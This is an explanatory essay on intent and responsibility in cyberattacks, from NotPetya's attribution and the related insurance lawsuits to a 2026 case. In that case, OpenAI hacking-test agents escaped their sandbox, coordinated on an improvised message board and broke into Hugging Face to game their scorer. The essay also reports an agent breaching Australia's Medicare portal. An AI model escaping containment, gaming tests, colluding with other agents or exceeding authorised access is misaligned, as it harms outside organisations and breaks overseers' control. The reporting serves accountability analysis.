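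The victims in Russia included the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. TechCentral considered them likely collateral damage because Evraz owned a large coal producer in Ukraine and Rosneft still appeared to have an operation there. If so, they were exposed through their Ukrainian businesses, as Maersk was.

### Blaming Russian military intelligence

Within days, ESET linked NotPetya to a group it calls TeleBots, better known as Sandworm, which had attacked Ukrainian companies before. The outbreak had started at firms already infected with the group's backdoor. ESET's *New TeleBots backdoor* (2018) describes another of the group's tools, which closely resembles part of the malware that caused a power cut in Kyiv in December 2016. ESET declined to name a state, because such technical links show that attacks are related but not who the attackers work for.

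In February 2018 Britain and then the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya. The White House statement, a few sentences long, accused the Russian military of "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" but presented no evidence. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia also blamed Russia. The United States imposed sanctions the following month, and the European Union did so in 2020. In October 2020 American prosecutors announced an indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. The officers have not been tried, so the charges remain allegations.

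Russia denied responsibility. *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, calling the accusations "unsubstantiated and groundless". Russia had also pointed out that its own computers were infected, although Peskov said at the time that the attack had done no serious damage there. The Russian infections are weak evidence that Russia was not behind the attack, because a Russian attack on Ukraine could easily have spread to Russian firms with Ukrainian offices. They are more relevant to intent, since Russian officers had little reason to want Rosneft among their victims.

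The White House described NotPetya as part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine, and also as "reckless and indiscriminate". In effect, it accused the attackers of harming Ukraine on purpose and of being reckless towards companies in other countries. Recklessness is a lesser charge than a deliberate worldwide attack, and the more serious charge would require evidence that the attackers wanted the foreign damage.

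Schouwenberg argues that treating NotPetya as one more attack on Ukraine ended public talk of invoking NATO's Article 5, under which members regard an attack on one as an attack on all. A government that accused Russia of deliberately attacking Denmark would have faced more pressure to go beyond sanctions. The word "reckless" may therefore reflect political caution as well as the evidence.

### Did the attackers want foreign victims?

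Some observers thought the foreign damage was part of the plan. Maschmeyer cites a view from WIRED's reporting that NotPetya was a political message warning companies not to operate in Ukraine. The tax program M.E.Doc would be a good way to deliver that message, because companies with no business in Ukraine had no reason to install it. Schouwenberg similarly suggests that NotPetya may have been an undeclared economic sanction, a possibility he considers neglected. He argues that such skilled attackers would have known that foreign firms used the software, and he sees no sign that they tried to spare those firms.

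M.E.Doc was also an obvious choice for attackers who only wanted to damage Ukraine's economy and didn't care about foreigners. NotPetya's restriction to internal addresses is evidence against a plan to cause as much havoc as possible around the world, since WannaCry had shown six weeks earlier how far a worm could spread by attacking random addresses. The restriction is still consistent with a plan to punish companies doing business in Ukraine, because those were the companies whose networks NotPetya could reach.

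The evidence for a political message would be better if foreign subsidiaries had received NotPetya and ordinary Ukrainian firms had not, but the known infections show the opposite pattern. Maschmeyer adds that observers have proposed several different messages, which suggests that Russia did not communicate any of them clearly. Schouwenberg accepts that nobody can prove the motive without access to the GRU's plans. The theory remains possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

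### What the attackers could have known

The backdoor provides stronger evidence that the attackers could have foreseen foreign damage. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has a registration number called an EDRPOU. The backdoor sent the attackers all the numbers it could find in M.E.Doc's data, along with email settings, user names and passwords. ESET considered the numbers extremely important because the attackers could use them to identify exactly which organisation was using each infected computer and decide what to do to it.

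The attackers could therefore have compiled a list of future victims. They could often have recognised a multinational's Ukrainian subsidiary by its name, and even more easily if an email address used the parent company's domain. They had at least five days to look between the June update and the attack, and perhaps longer, because two earlier updates also contained a backdoor.

The attackers may have collected the registration numbers for spying, and no public evidence shows whether anyone checked the list before launching NotPetya. A registration number also does not show how far a company's network extends, so an attacker who checked the list carefully could have recognised Maersk's Ukrainian office without realising that an infected server there could shut down ports in other countries.

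But the group already had experience with connections of this kind. According to ESET, between January and March 2017 it broke into a Ukrainian software company and used VPN links to enter the internal networks of several financial institutions. The group therefore knew that an intruder could get from one company's network into another's, and it probably considered that a program that spread automatically could do the same.

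The attackers also took few precautions. Published analyses of NotPetya describe no target check that limited the damage to computers in Ukraine, whereas Stuxnet's operators had written a detailed one for a particular plant. A check of a computer's language or time zone would have been crude and missed some Ukrainian targets, but it could have spared most of Maersk's machines abroad. The attackers could perhaps also have used the registration numbers to exclude foreign subsidiaries when they sent the payload, but if they had that option, they did not use it for Maersk.

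The restriction to internal addresses is the main evidence that the attackers tried to limit the spread. Nick FitzGerald, a researcher at ESET, told SecurityBrief Asia that it could be expected to keep NotPetya largely within its victims' networks. Minárik thinks it was probably meant to make the attack more targeted. But attackers interested only in doing damage might have made the same choice, because computers inside a company often accept the same passwords and are less well protected from one another than from the internet. As with the limits in the Morris worm and Stuxnet, the design does not show whether the attackers were concerned about outsiders.

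Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, concluded two days after the attack that whoever was responsible had been unconcerned about collateral damage, much of it in Russia. He called this highly unusual for a state.

### Did they lose control?

ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov wrote that the attackers had targeted businesses in Ukraine and "apparently underestimated" how well the malware would spread, according to CyberScoop's *Early indications point to Sandworm hacking group for global ransomware attack*. A year later, ESET still described the large companies affected worldwide as "most probably" unintended collateral damage.

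An earlier attack through M.E.Doc may help explain such a mistake. On 18 May 2017, the group used a backdoored update to release XData, a ransomware program that also used stolen passwords to spread inside company networks. It infected only 134 victims, most of them in Ukraine. ESET suggested that the number was low because M.E.Doc's maker had released a clean update the day before, which removed the backdoor from most customers' computers. If the attackers treated XData as a rehearsal, they could have greatly underestimated what the same method would do with the backdoor still in place.

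Maschmeyer's more general explanation is that secret operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so improving one usually makes the others worse. Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* explains that attackers who hurry have less time to study a system and refine their methods, so they tend to achieve weaker effects and less control. The group built NotPetya in about six months and made it spread automatically to achieve scale. In Maschmeyer's view, the group could then neither predict nor control the result, and the scale of the damage was accidental.

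Maschmeyer mainly compares NotPetya with BadRabbit, which the same group released in October 2017. BadRabbit used largely the same code, but victims could recover their files, and it reached only about 200 targets, mostly through a fake software update that people had to click on. Maschmeyer says it took twelve months to develop and concludes that the extra time gave the group more control, but that this control reduced the attack's impact.

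Maschmeyer's comparison of NotPetya and BadRabbit is suggestive, but the two programs are not independent. He dates the start of work on BadRabbit to around September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya began, so BadRabbit's twelve months of development include the whole period in which the group was building NotPetya. The group could also learn from NotPetya's results. And 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is strange if a Russian agency had improved its control. Maschmeyer answers that the group reached its important Ukrainian targets by another route and used the websites as a decoy.

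One of his supporting details is also mistaken. He writes that M.E.Doc's maker released a clean update days before NotPetya struck, and cites ESET's remark about "an unexpected event for the attackers". That remark referred to the update of 17 May and the XData attack. ESET's analysis lists the last update before NotPetya, on 22 June, as containing the backdoor.

The larger difficulty is that attackers can lose control of a program and still have been reckless in releasing it. Someone who releases a program knowing that it may spread beyond anyone's control has accepted that risk, even if the result is worse than expected. Maschmeyer makes a good case that the attackers could not predict how far NotPetya would spread. If they knew they could not predict this, that supports the White House's charge of recklessness.

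The attackers wanted to disable Ukrainian organisations, but for the damage abroad, recklessness is the best-supported charge. They almost certainly knew that M.E.Doc's customers included local offices of foreign companies, because their own backdoor collected the means to identify them. They had used VPN links earlier that year, so they probably realised that NotPetya might spread from those offices to the rest of a company, and no known military need justified the risk. They may still have been surprised that it disabled a company like Maersk almost everywhere at once.

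### What lawyers made of it

Two American military law specialists, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, assessed the attack within weeks, before any Western government had formally blamed Russia. Schmitt was lead author of the Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. According to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*, they thought NotPetya by itself was not serious enough to count as a use of force under the United Nations Charter. But they thought the law of war applied if Russia was responsible, because Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict.

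The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks on civilian objects and the use of weapons that cannot be directed at a military target. Schmitt and Biller concluded that NotPetya violated both rules and was probably a war crime, provided that it qualified as an "attack". Lawyers agreed that a cyber operation is an attack if it kills, injures or causes physical damage. They disagreed about whether permanently disabling a computer is enough, and even more about whether temporarily disabling one is. NotPetya mostly destroyed data, so Schmitt and Biller's conclusion depended on this unsettled question.

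Biller said of self-replicating malware, "You have no control", and cited NotPetya's spread to many countries as proof. This is too strong as a general claim, since operators can write limits into a worm before releasing it. But the restriction in NotPetya would not have helped the attackers legally, because limiting an attack to companies that pay Ukrainian taxes does not limit it to military targets. The victims in Ukraine included banks, media organisations and civilian health networks, so the attackers would have had to explain why they attacked civilians even if NotPetya had never left the country.

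The law was less helpful to victims outside Ukraine. Biller first asked whether the attacking state was in an armed conflict with the affected one. Russia was not at war with Denmark, so the damage to Maersk's Danish computers fell under peacetime rules, which were harder to apply to a program that destroyed data without killing anyone.

According to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, only Estonia and later the European Union directly mentioned international law when they condemned NotPetya, and no government claimed that it amounted to a use of force. But the insurers of two large victims, Merck and Mondelēz, refused to pay, arguing that the attack was warlike.

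## The insurance lawsuits over NotPetya

Merck, an American drug maker, and Mondelēz, which makes Oreo biscuits, had property insurance that covered damage to computer data. Their policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The companies would therefore have to bear the cost themselves if one of these had launched NotPetya and the attack counted as hostile or warlike.

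### What Merck claimed

NotPetya entered Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) reports that the malware infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck alleged losses of more than $1.4 billion, according to Simpson Thacher's *War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage For Malware Claims* (2022). Merck had 26 "all risks" policies, which cover any loss they do not specifically exclude. Together they provided up to $1.75 billion in coverage above a $150 million deductible.

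The insurers first expressly raised the war exclusion in March 2018, a month after the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya. Merck sued in early August. Later that month most of the insurers denied coverage, citing their consultant Kroll, which had concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia had "very likely" orchestrated the attack. Many insurers later settled. The eight left at the appeal were disputing $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's total cover.

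The policies' section on computer failures applied only to "a malicious act directed at the NAMED INSURED". An insurer could have argued that the attackers had directed NotPetya at Ukraine, not at Merck. The appeal judges treated the loss as covered unless an exclusion applied, and did not discuss whether anyone had meant to attack Merck.

### How the courts left Russia's role undecided

For the exclusion to apply, the insurers had to prove that the action was hostile or warlike and that a government, a military force or an agent of either was responsible. The parties disagreed about whether Russia was responsible, but the trial judge did not need to decide, because he found that NotPetya was not the kind of act the exclusion described, whoever had launched it.

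The judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, without a full trial. He wrote that insurers had used almost the same wording in the war exclusion for many years while cyberattacks, including attacks by states, became common. They could have changed the wording to exclude such attacks but did not, so Merck was entitled to expect that the exclusion applied only to "traditional forms of warfare".

The appeal court upheld the ruling in May 2023. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit NotPetya and relied on "hostile", which they said covered any act showing ill will or a desire to harm, as long as a government was behind it. The judges held that the exclusion required military action. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the policyholder's favour, so the judges refused to give "hostile" its broadest dictionary meaning. They said the result would be the same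 whether a private actor or a government had instigated the attack.

The insurers' definition would also have excluded much more than NotPetya from coverage. A foreign spy agency that damaged a server while stealing a company's designs, for example, would be showing ill will too.

### The insurers' better argument

The insurers had a stronger case if they could show that NotPetya was a military operation. American prosecutors blamed Russian military intelligence officers, and the program destroyed data in Ukraine, where Russia was already fighting. In *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, the law firm Kennedys criticised the trial ruling and described NotPetya as an attack on Ukraine by the military arm of the Russian government.

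If that is right, it should not matter that Merck was a bystander. In a case from the Vietnam War, a milk plant near Saigon burned down after an unidentified aircraft dropped a flare that drifted onto it. An American court applied a war exclusion because the flare was part of a military operation, although nothing suggested that anyone had aimed at the plant.

The New Jersey judges answered that NotPetya was an attack on an accounting software company and its civilian customers, "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". This is the least convincing part of their opinion. Russia and Ukraine were in an armed conflict, as Schmitt and Biller had pointed out. An attack can also be military when its victims are civilians. The judges themselves cited an old ruling that a war exclusion applied to a passenger on the *Lusitania*, a liner sunk by a German submarine.

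They also compared NotPetya to the collision of two merchant ships in a wartime convoy. The war was the reason for the convoy, but bad navigation caused the collision, so the loss did not count as a war loss. The comparison is weak because the collision was an accident, whereas somebody launched NotPetya to destroy data.

The judges' argument from the history of these exclusions was stronger. Courts had applied them to soldiers who died in Korea and to veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam, but never to a cyberattack. Insurers that wanted to exclude state hacking could have said so in their policies. This is a good reason to make them pay, but it does not rule out that NotPetya was a military operation. The judges also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, so an attack that disabled air defences during an invasion could lead to a different result.

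The insurers appealed again. The Supreme Court of New Jersey dismissed the case in January 2024 because the parties had agreed to end it (*Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*, 2024). The terms of their agreement are confidential, according to Help Net Security's *Reading between the lines of a cyber insurance policy* (2026).

### Mondelēz v. Zurich

Mondelēz said NotPetya hit 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops and cost it more than $100 million, SC Media reported. Its policy expressly covered damage from "the malicious introduction of machine code or instruction". Its insurer, Zurich, refused to pay, and Mondelēz sued in Illinois in October 2018.

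The exclusion in this policy, which Masters (2022) reproduces, applied to loss "directly or indirectly" caused by hostile or warlike action, whatever else contributed. This wording made it easier to connect a loss to such an action, but Zurich still had to show that NotPetya was one. According to *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022), the two sides settled on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close. They did not disclose the terms.

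### What Lloyd's required from 2023

Craig Dunn of the insurance broker Aon said that NotPetya had left the whole market feeling its war exclusions were not fit for purpose, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. In August 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London ordered its syndicates, the groups that sell insurance there, to change the war exclusions in standalone cyber policies from 31 March 2023. The order did not apply to property policies like Merck's.

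Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) sets out the minimum requirements for a policy. The policy must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function. It must also make clear whether it covers computers outside the affected state and how the parties will decide which state was responsible.

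Insurers have written many versions since. Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, Rachel Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorted them into types. The main ones are:

| Type | State-backed attack outside a war | State-backed attack as part of a war | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cover | No cover | Allowed |
| 2 | No cover if the attack significantly impairs a state | No cover | Allowed |
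| 3 | As type 2, but computers outside the impaired state stay covered | No cover | Allowed |
| 4 | As type 3 | Computers outside the warring states stay covered | Barred for policies starting from 1 January 2025 |
| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but the test is whether a state responded with force and the attack had a broad effect on infrastructure | No cover | Allowed |

All the cyberattack exclusions apply only to attacks by states, but only type 1 applies to every such attack. The others mostly also depend on the attack's effect. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), a model clause whose text dates from January 2023, fits type 3 despite its number. Outside a war, it applies if an attack has "a major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or if it has such an impact on the state's functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking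 or health care.

This clause applies whether the attackers meant to harm the policyholder or to cripple a country, as long as they used a computer to disrupt a system or interfere with data. Turk mentions motive when she explains the policy, writing that states may intend such attacks to disrupt other states and may therefore design them to cause widespread failures. But the model clause depends on the result, which an insurer can establish much more easily than a foreign officer's aims.

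An attack's purpose could still matter as evidence that it was "part of a war". Suppose another NotPetya spread from Ukraine to a company's computers in New Jersey, and the company had a type 3 policy. Even if the attack impaired Ukraine badly enough to trigger the exclusion there, the computers in New Jersey would stay covered because they were outside the impaired state, unless the attack was part of a war. The clause defines war as armed conflict involving physical force, declared or not, which would probably include the fighting in Ukraine in 2017. The parties would argue about whether the attack was part of that fighting, much as Merck and its insurers argued about the word "hostile". A type 4 clause would protect the company either way, but Lloyd's barred syndicates from using those clauses unless they sell the extra cover separately.

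### The clauses in 2025 and 2026

Some insurers now sell that cover. In May 2025 Markel began offering up to $5 million for indirect losses from an act of war, according to Insurance Journal's *Markel Launches Affirmative Cyber Product for Collateral War Cover* (2025). That limit is less than 0.5% of Merck's claim. Canopius (2026) announced a product in April 2026 that covers state-sponsored attacks carried out as part of a physical conflict.

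The clauses remain "largely untested", Simmons & Simmons wrote in March 2026. The firm notes that nobody knows, for example, how long an impairment has to last or whether the attribution has to come from a government. In *Cyber war clauses*, the Lloyd's Market Association declines to advise whether any of the published clauses will be effective.

An attack that month on Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, could have been a test. It disrupted the company's manufacturing for three weeks, and Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility. But Stryker was self-insured, according to DCOD's *Cyberassurance* (2026), so it had no outside insurer to refuse the claim.

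Slow attribution can delay payment even when the exclusion turns out not to apply. In 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards with breaking into companies. Rosanes (2026) wrote in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* that cyber policies should probably cover such intrusions, but that slow attribution was one reason claims stalled. The British and American governments took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya.

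Older war exclusions are still common outside Lloyd's, and in July 2026 an English court read one broadly. Explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The operator claimed €580 million. Its policies excluded loss "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of" war, and the court held that the war needed only to be a significant cause of the loss for the exclusion to apply, according to Mondaq's *Nord Stream Ruling Broadens The Reach Of War Exclusions*.

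The insurers won although nobody had established who planted the explosives. In *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A*, the judge, Dame Clare Moulder (2026), considered what would have motivated each possible culprit. The operator's expert pointed to some evidence that Ukrainians had planned such an attack as early as 2014. Moulder replied that if they had waited until after the invasion to carry it out, this supported the inference that the war was an indirect cause.

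Merck's insurers would have had a better case with the Nord Stream wording. They could have argued that NotPetya was a consequence of Russia's conflict with Ukraine, without having to show that the hacking was itself a warlike act. They would still have needed to prove that the conflict was a war, and an American court might have read the wording less favorably to insurers.

### What the rulings can show about states

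The Merck ruling is poor evidence of how governments should judge NotPetya. The judges resolved doubts against the insurers because insurers draft the exclusions and can change them. A government deciding whether another state attacked it has no reason to resolve doubts that way. Russia was not a party to the case, and the judges made no finding about who launched NotPetya or what damage the attackers expected.

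In 1953, the family of a soldier killed in Korea argued in a New Jersey court that the United States was not legally at war there because Congress had not declared war. The court held that "war" in a private contract has its ordinary meaning, whatever the conflict's legal or political status. An event can therefore be a war for an insurer but not for a government, and presumably the reverse.

The ruling shows that a state can be responsible for a destructive cyberattack without a court finding the attack "hostile or warlike" in the ordinary sense. Governments similarly blamed Russia for NotPetya without claiming that it had used force. Four law professors, some of them former government lawyers, told the appeal court that the United States had been careful not to broaden the legal meaning of "war" and "hostilities" to cover malicious hacking. The judges reached a compatible result, but they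 relied on contract law and earlier insurance cases.

Governments' decisions may affect insurance more directly than insurance rulings affect governments. Under a type 5 clause, the exclusion for attacks outside a war depends partly on whether a state responds with force. Governments responded to NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges, so that exclusion would not have applied.

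## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: AI agents that chose their own target

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents spent a weekend moving through the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. These agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face learned whose agents they were within days of announcing the attack because OpenAI came forward, whereas the courts in the Merck case never decided who launched NotPetya.

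### What the intrusion revealed by itself

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". The company recorded more than 17,000 actions across a swarm of short-lived machines. It found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign that anyone had altered its public models and datasets. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

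The records showed how the intruder worked but not who it was, and Hugging Face did not know which AI model was behind the agents. It suggested either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. In both cases the company assumed that a hostile outsider had turned somebody else's model into a weapon, and both suggestions were wrong. Its analysts also tried to separate real damage from "decoy activity", but some of those decoys may have been failed attempts, since most of the agents' actions achieved nothing.

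Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote in a post after OpenAI had confirmed its involvement that the company had suspected the attack "might have come from a frontier lab", meaning a developer of the most advanced models, because the agent was so sophisticated (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The disclosure of 16 July does not mention this suspicion. The agent's sophistication could at most suggest who had built the model, since a criminal or a foreign intelligence service might have been using it.

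On 27 July, Hugging Face published a longer timeline of the attack, which contained two better clues to the motive. According to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to two tests of AI hacking skills, ExploitGym and CyberGym. The agents also showed restraint. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

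These clues are easy to interpret now that the operator is known, but on 16 July they would have fitted several explanations. A criminal might have wanted the same datasets to improve a hacking tool, and a careful spy would have avoided causing damage for fear of discovery. The evidence made sabotage unlikely, but it could not show that the intrusion was an accident.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI did not know either. On 19 July, an alert pointed its security team to unusual activity on its own network, where the agents had been breaking into research systems since 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the investigators connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. According to a timeline that the software developer Simon Willison compiled from OpenAI's video explaining the incident, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke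 some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

The operators of Stuxnet and NotPetya knew they had launched an attack, even if they misjudged where it would spread. But for about a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that the company had attacked anyone. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 16 July whether it was responsible, OpenAI could have honestly but wrongly denied it.

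OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. They ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that month, and a more capable research model. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to help with hacking to measure the most they could do. The agents had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to find material that would help them pass the test.

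This identified who was behind the intrusion and gave Hugging Face an explanation of the motive that it could check against its own records. It made little difference to the repairs, which the company had already begun. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first accounts described materially different ways in, and that OpenAI did not say what data the agents had reached. Later reports described the two ways in as successive steps of one attack.

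### What "no malicious intent" rested on

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Delangue wrote of OpenAI, "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent on their part", as TechCentral.ie reported. He made no claim there about what the agents had been trying to do.

He had little evidence beyond OpenAI's word, his own company's unfinished investigation and the help OpenAI was giving it. No public record suggests that he had seen the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which would have been the most direct evidence. OpenAI's explanation did fit what Hugging Face could see, and OpenAI had little apparent reason to lie, because admitting that it had lost control of its own models reflected badly on it as a company that sells them.

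Better evidence came on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They found that nearly all the agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks and that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the period under study and could remove non-public information, but METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it said so.

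Delangue's statement therefore holds up, but of the levels of intent described earlier, it rules out only purpose. OpenAI could still have been reckless or negligent, and METR had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. Delangue did not treat the matter as closed. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that four days later he asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

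### The goal, the target and the reason

OpenAI gave the agents the goal of solving ExploitGym tasks. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. They were supposed to work alone, without internet access, and Hugging Face had no part in the exercise.

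The agents chose the target themselves, in stages. Many had tasks that could not be solved, because the flaw they had to use did not give access to the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them ended up sharing ideas on an improvised message board. On 9 July, one noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar test, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day, another agent found working credentials that someone had exposed online. On 11 July, an agent posted a way into Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 eventually took part.

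Hugging Face was a place where the agents might find useful material, and it became their main target once there was a way in. No single decision by one agent explains the choice. Some agents also thought its computers might host the programs they had to attack, though METR could not work out why they thought so.

Hugging Face and METR gave different reasons for the attack. Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR could also read the agents' chains of thought (the text such models write while working through a problem) and found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had discovered how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag.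 They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. An agent could have submitted the calculated flag and passed. OpenAI acknowledges that the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

The two explanations overlap. METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scorer while 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or attempts were the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, so the proportions are rough. OpenAI's report, published the same day, also described the agents' preoccupation with the scorer but called looking up solutions a primary driver.

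Whether the agents wanted the answers or wanted to know how answers are marked hardly matters to Hugging Face, since they wanted to cheat on a test either way. It matters more to anyone trying to infer intent from an intrusion. Either motive would lead an agent to open the same datasets, and Hugging Face seems to have missed the more common one even though it had detailed logs, had recovered some of the agents' own records and knew what test they were taking.

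### Whose intent counts

METR found from the agents' chains of thought that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts early press coverage, which suggested that the agents had not understood what they were doing. Forlini wrote that they may not even have considered it cheating. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of those already active on the message board joined, usually because they thought the results would be useful to the group.

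If a person had written those lines, an investigator would call the break-in purposeful. It is disputed whether an AI system can have intentions in the same sense, but explaining the attack does not require settling that question. The written reasoning is good evidence of why the agents picked Hugging Face, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to.

The agents' choice of their own target separates this case from the worms. Stuxnet's target check recorded its developers' decision about what to attack, whereas OpenAI's instructions did not include a decision to target Hugging Face. The agents chose it after launch, based partly on a false belief about the scorer, so someone who read every instruction beforehand could not have predicted which company they would attack.

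Even if OpenAI did not expect an attack on Hugging Face, that does not clear it of responsibility. An operator who lets a system choose how to reach a goal will rarely foresee the particular victim, so a test that required such foresight would excuse almost all of these operators. A more useful question is whether OpenAI knew that its agents might break into someone's computers.

OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The team blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July without the monitoring of agents' reasoning that it used on much of its other work. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted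 staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. As in the dockyard example, one part of the organisation had seen signs of danger while another approved going ahead.

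The published evidence supports a finding of negligence. OpenAI asked capable models to attack software, weakened their safeguards, gave some of them impossible tasks and did not watch them closely, although agents had already got around its restrictions. A finding of recklessness would require evidence that someone who could have stopped the tests understood the risk to outsiders and went ahead anyway. OpenAI in effect denies this in its account, and the only outside investigation did not cover the question.

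### Anthropic and the Medicare portal

Agents belonging to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic have also hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Another break-in by an OpenAI agent happened in June 2026, during a research task rather than a hacking test. The agent was researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, and was supposed to use public statistics. When it could not get the data it was looking for from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it exploited a flaw and opened internal files. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that these files contained no individual patient records, and quotes OpenAI as saying, "We did not intend for this activity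 to occur".

In this case, the assignment led the agent to the right website, and only the method was unauthorised. That makes the statement of intent easier to believe, since looking up spending on skin cream doesn't require hacking a portal. But confining hacking tests more securely would not have been enough, because an ordinary research task also led to a break-in.

Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not detected its intruder. OpenAI told the agency by email on 10 September, nearly three months after the breach. TechRadar says in one place that OpenAI discovered the breach in July and in another that it did so in mid-August, so the company waited at least several weeks on either date. The prime minister announced the breach later in September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's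 Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age reports that he called the response "not good enough" and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. A victim who does not know about a breach cannot ask whether anyone intended it. Kwon also said OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

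### Apologies, investigations and lawsuits

OpenAI apologised publicly to Australians. By October the Australian government was reviewing the breach, including whether it had broken the law. The government was also considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome such a duty.

Schneier asked in August why US prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, pointing out that Morris's worm was also an experiment that had escaped the lab. A difference in intent weakens the comparison. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and the appeal court held only that prosecutors did not have to prove he meant to cause damage. In the Hugging Face case, the intent to enter is missing, so prosecutors would need to show that someone at OpenAI wanted the agents to break into outside systems, or persuade a court to treat the agents'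 deliberate break-in as the company's own act.

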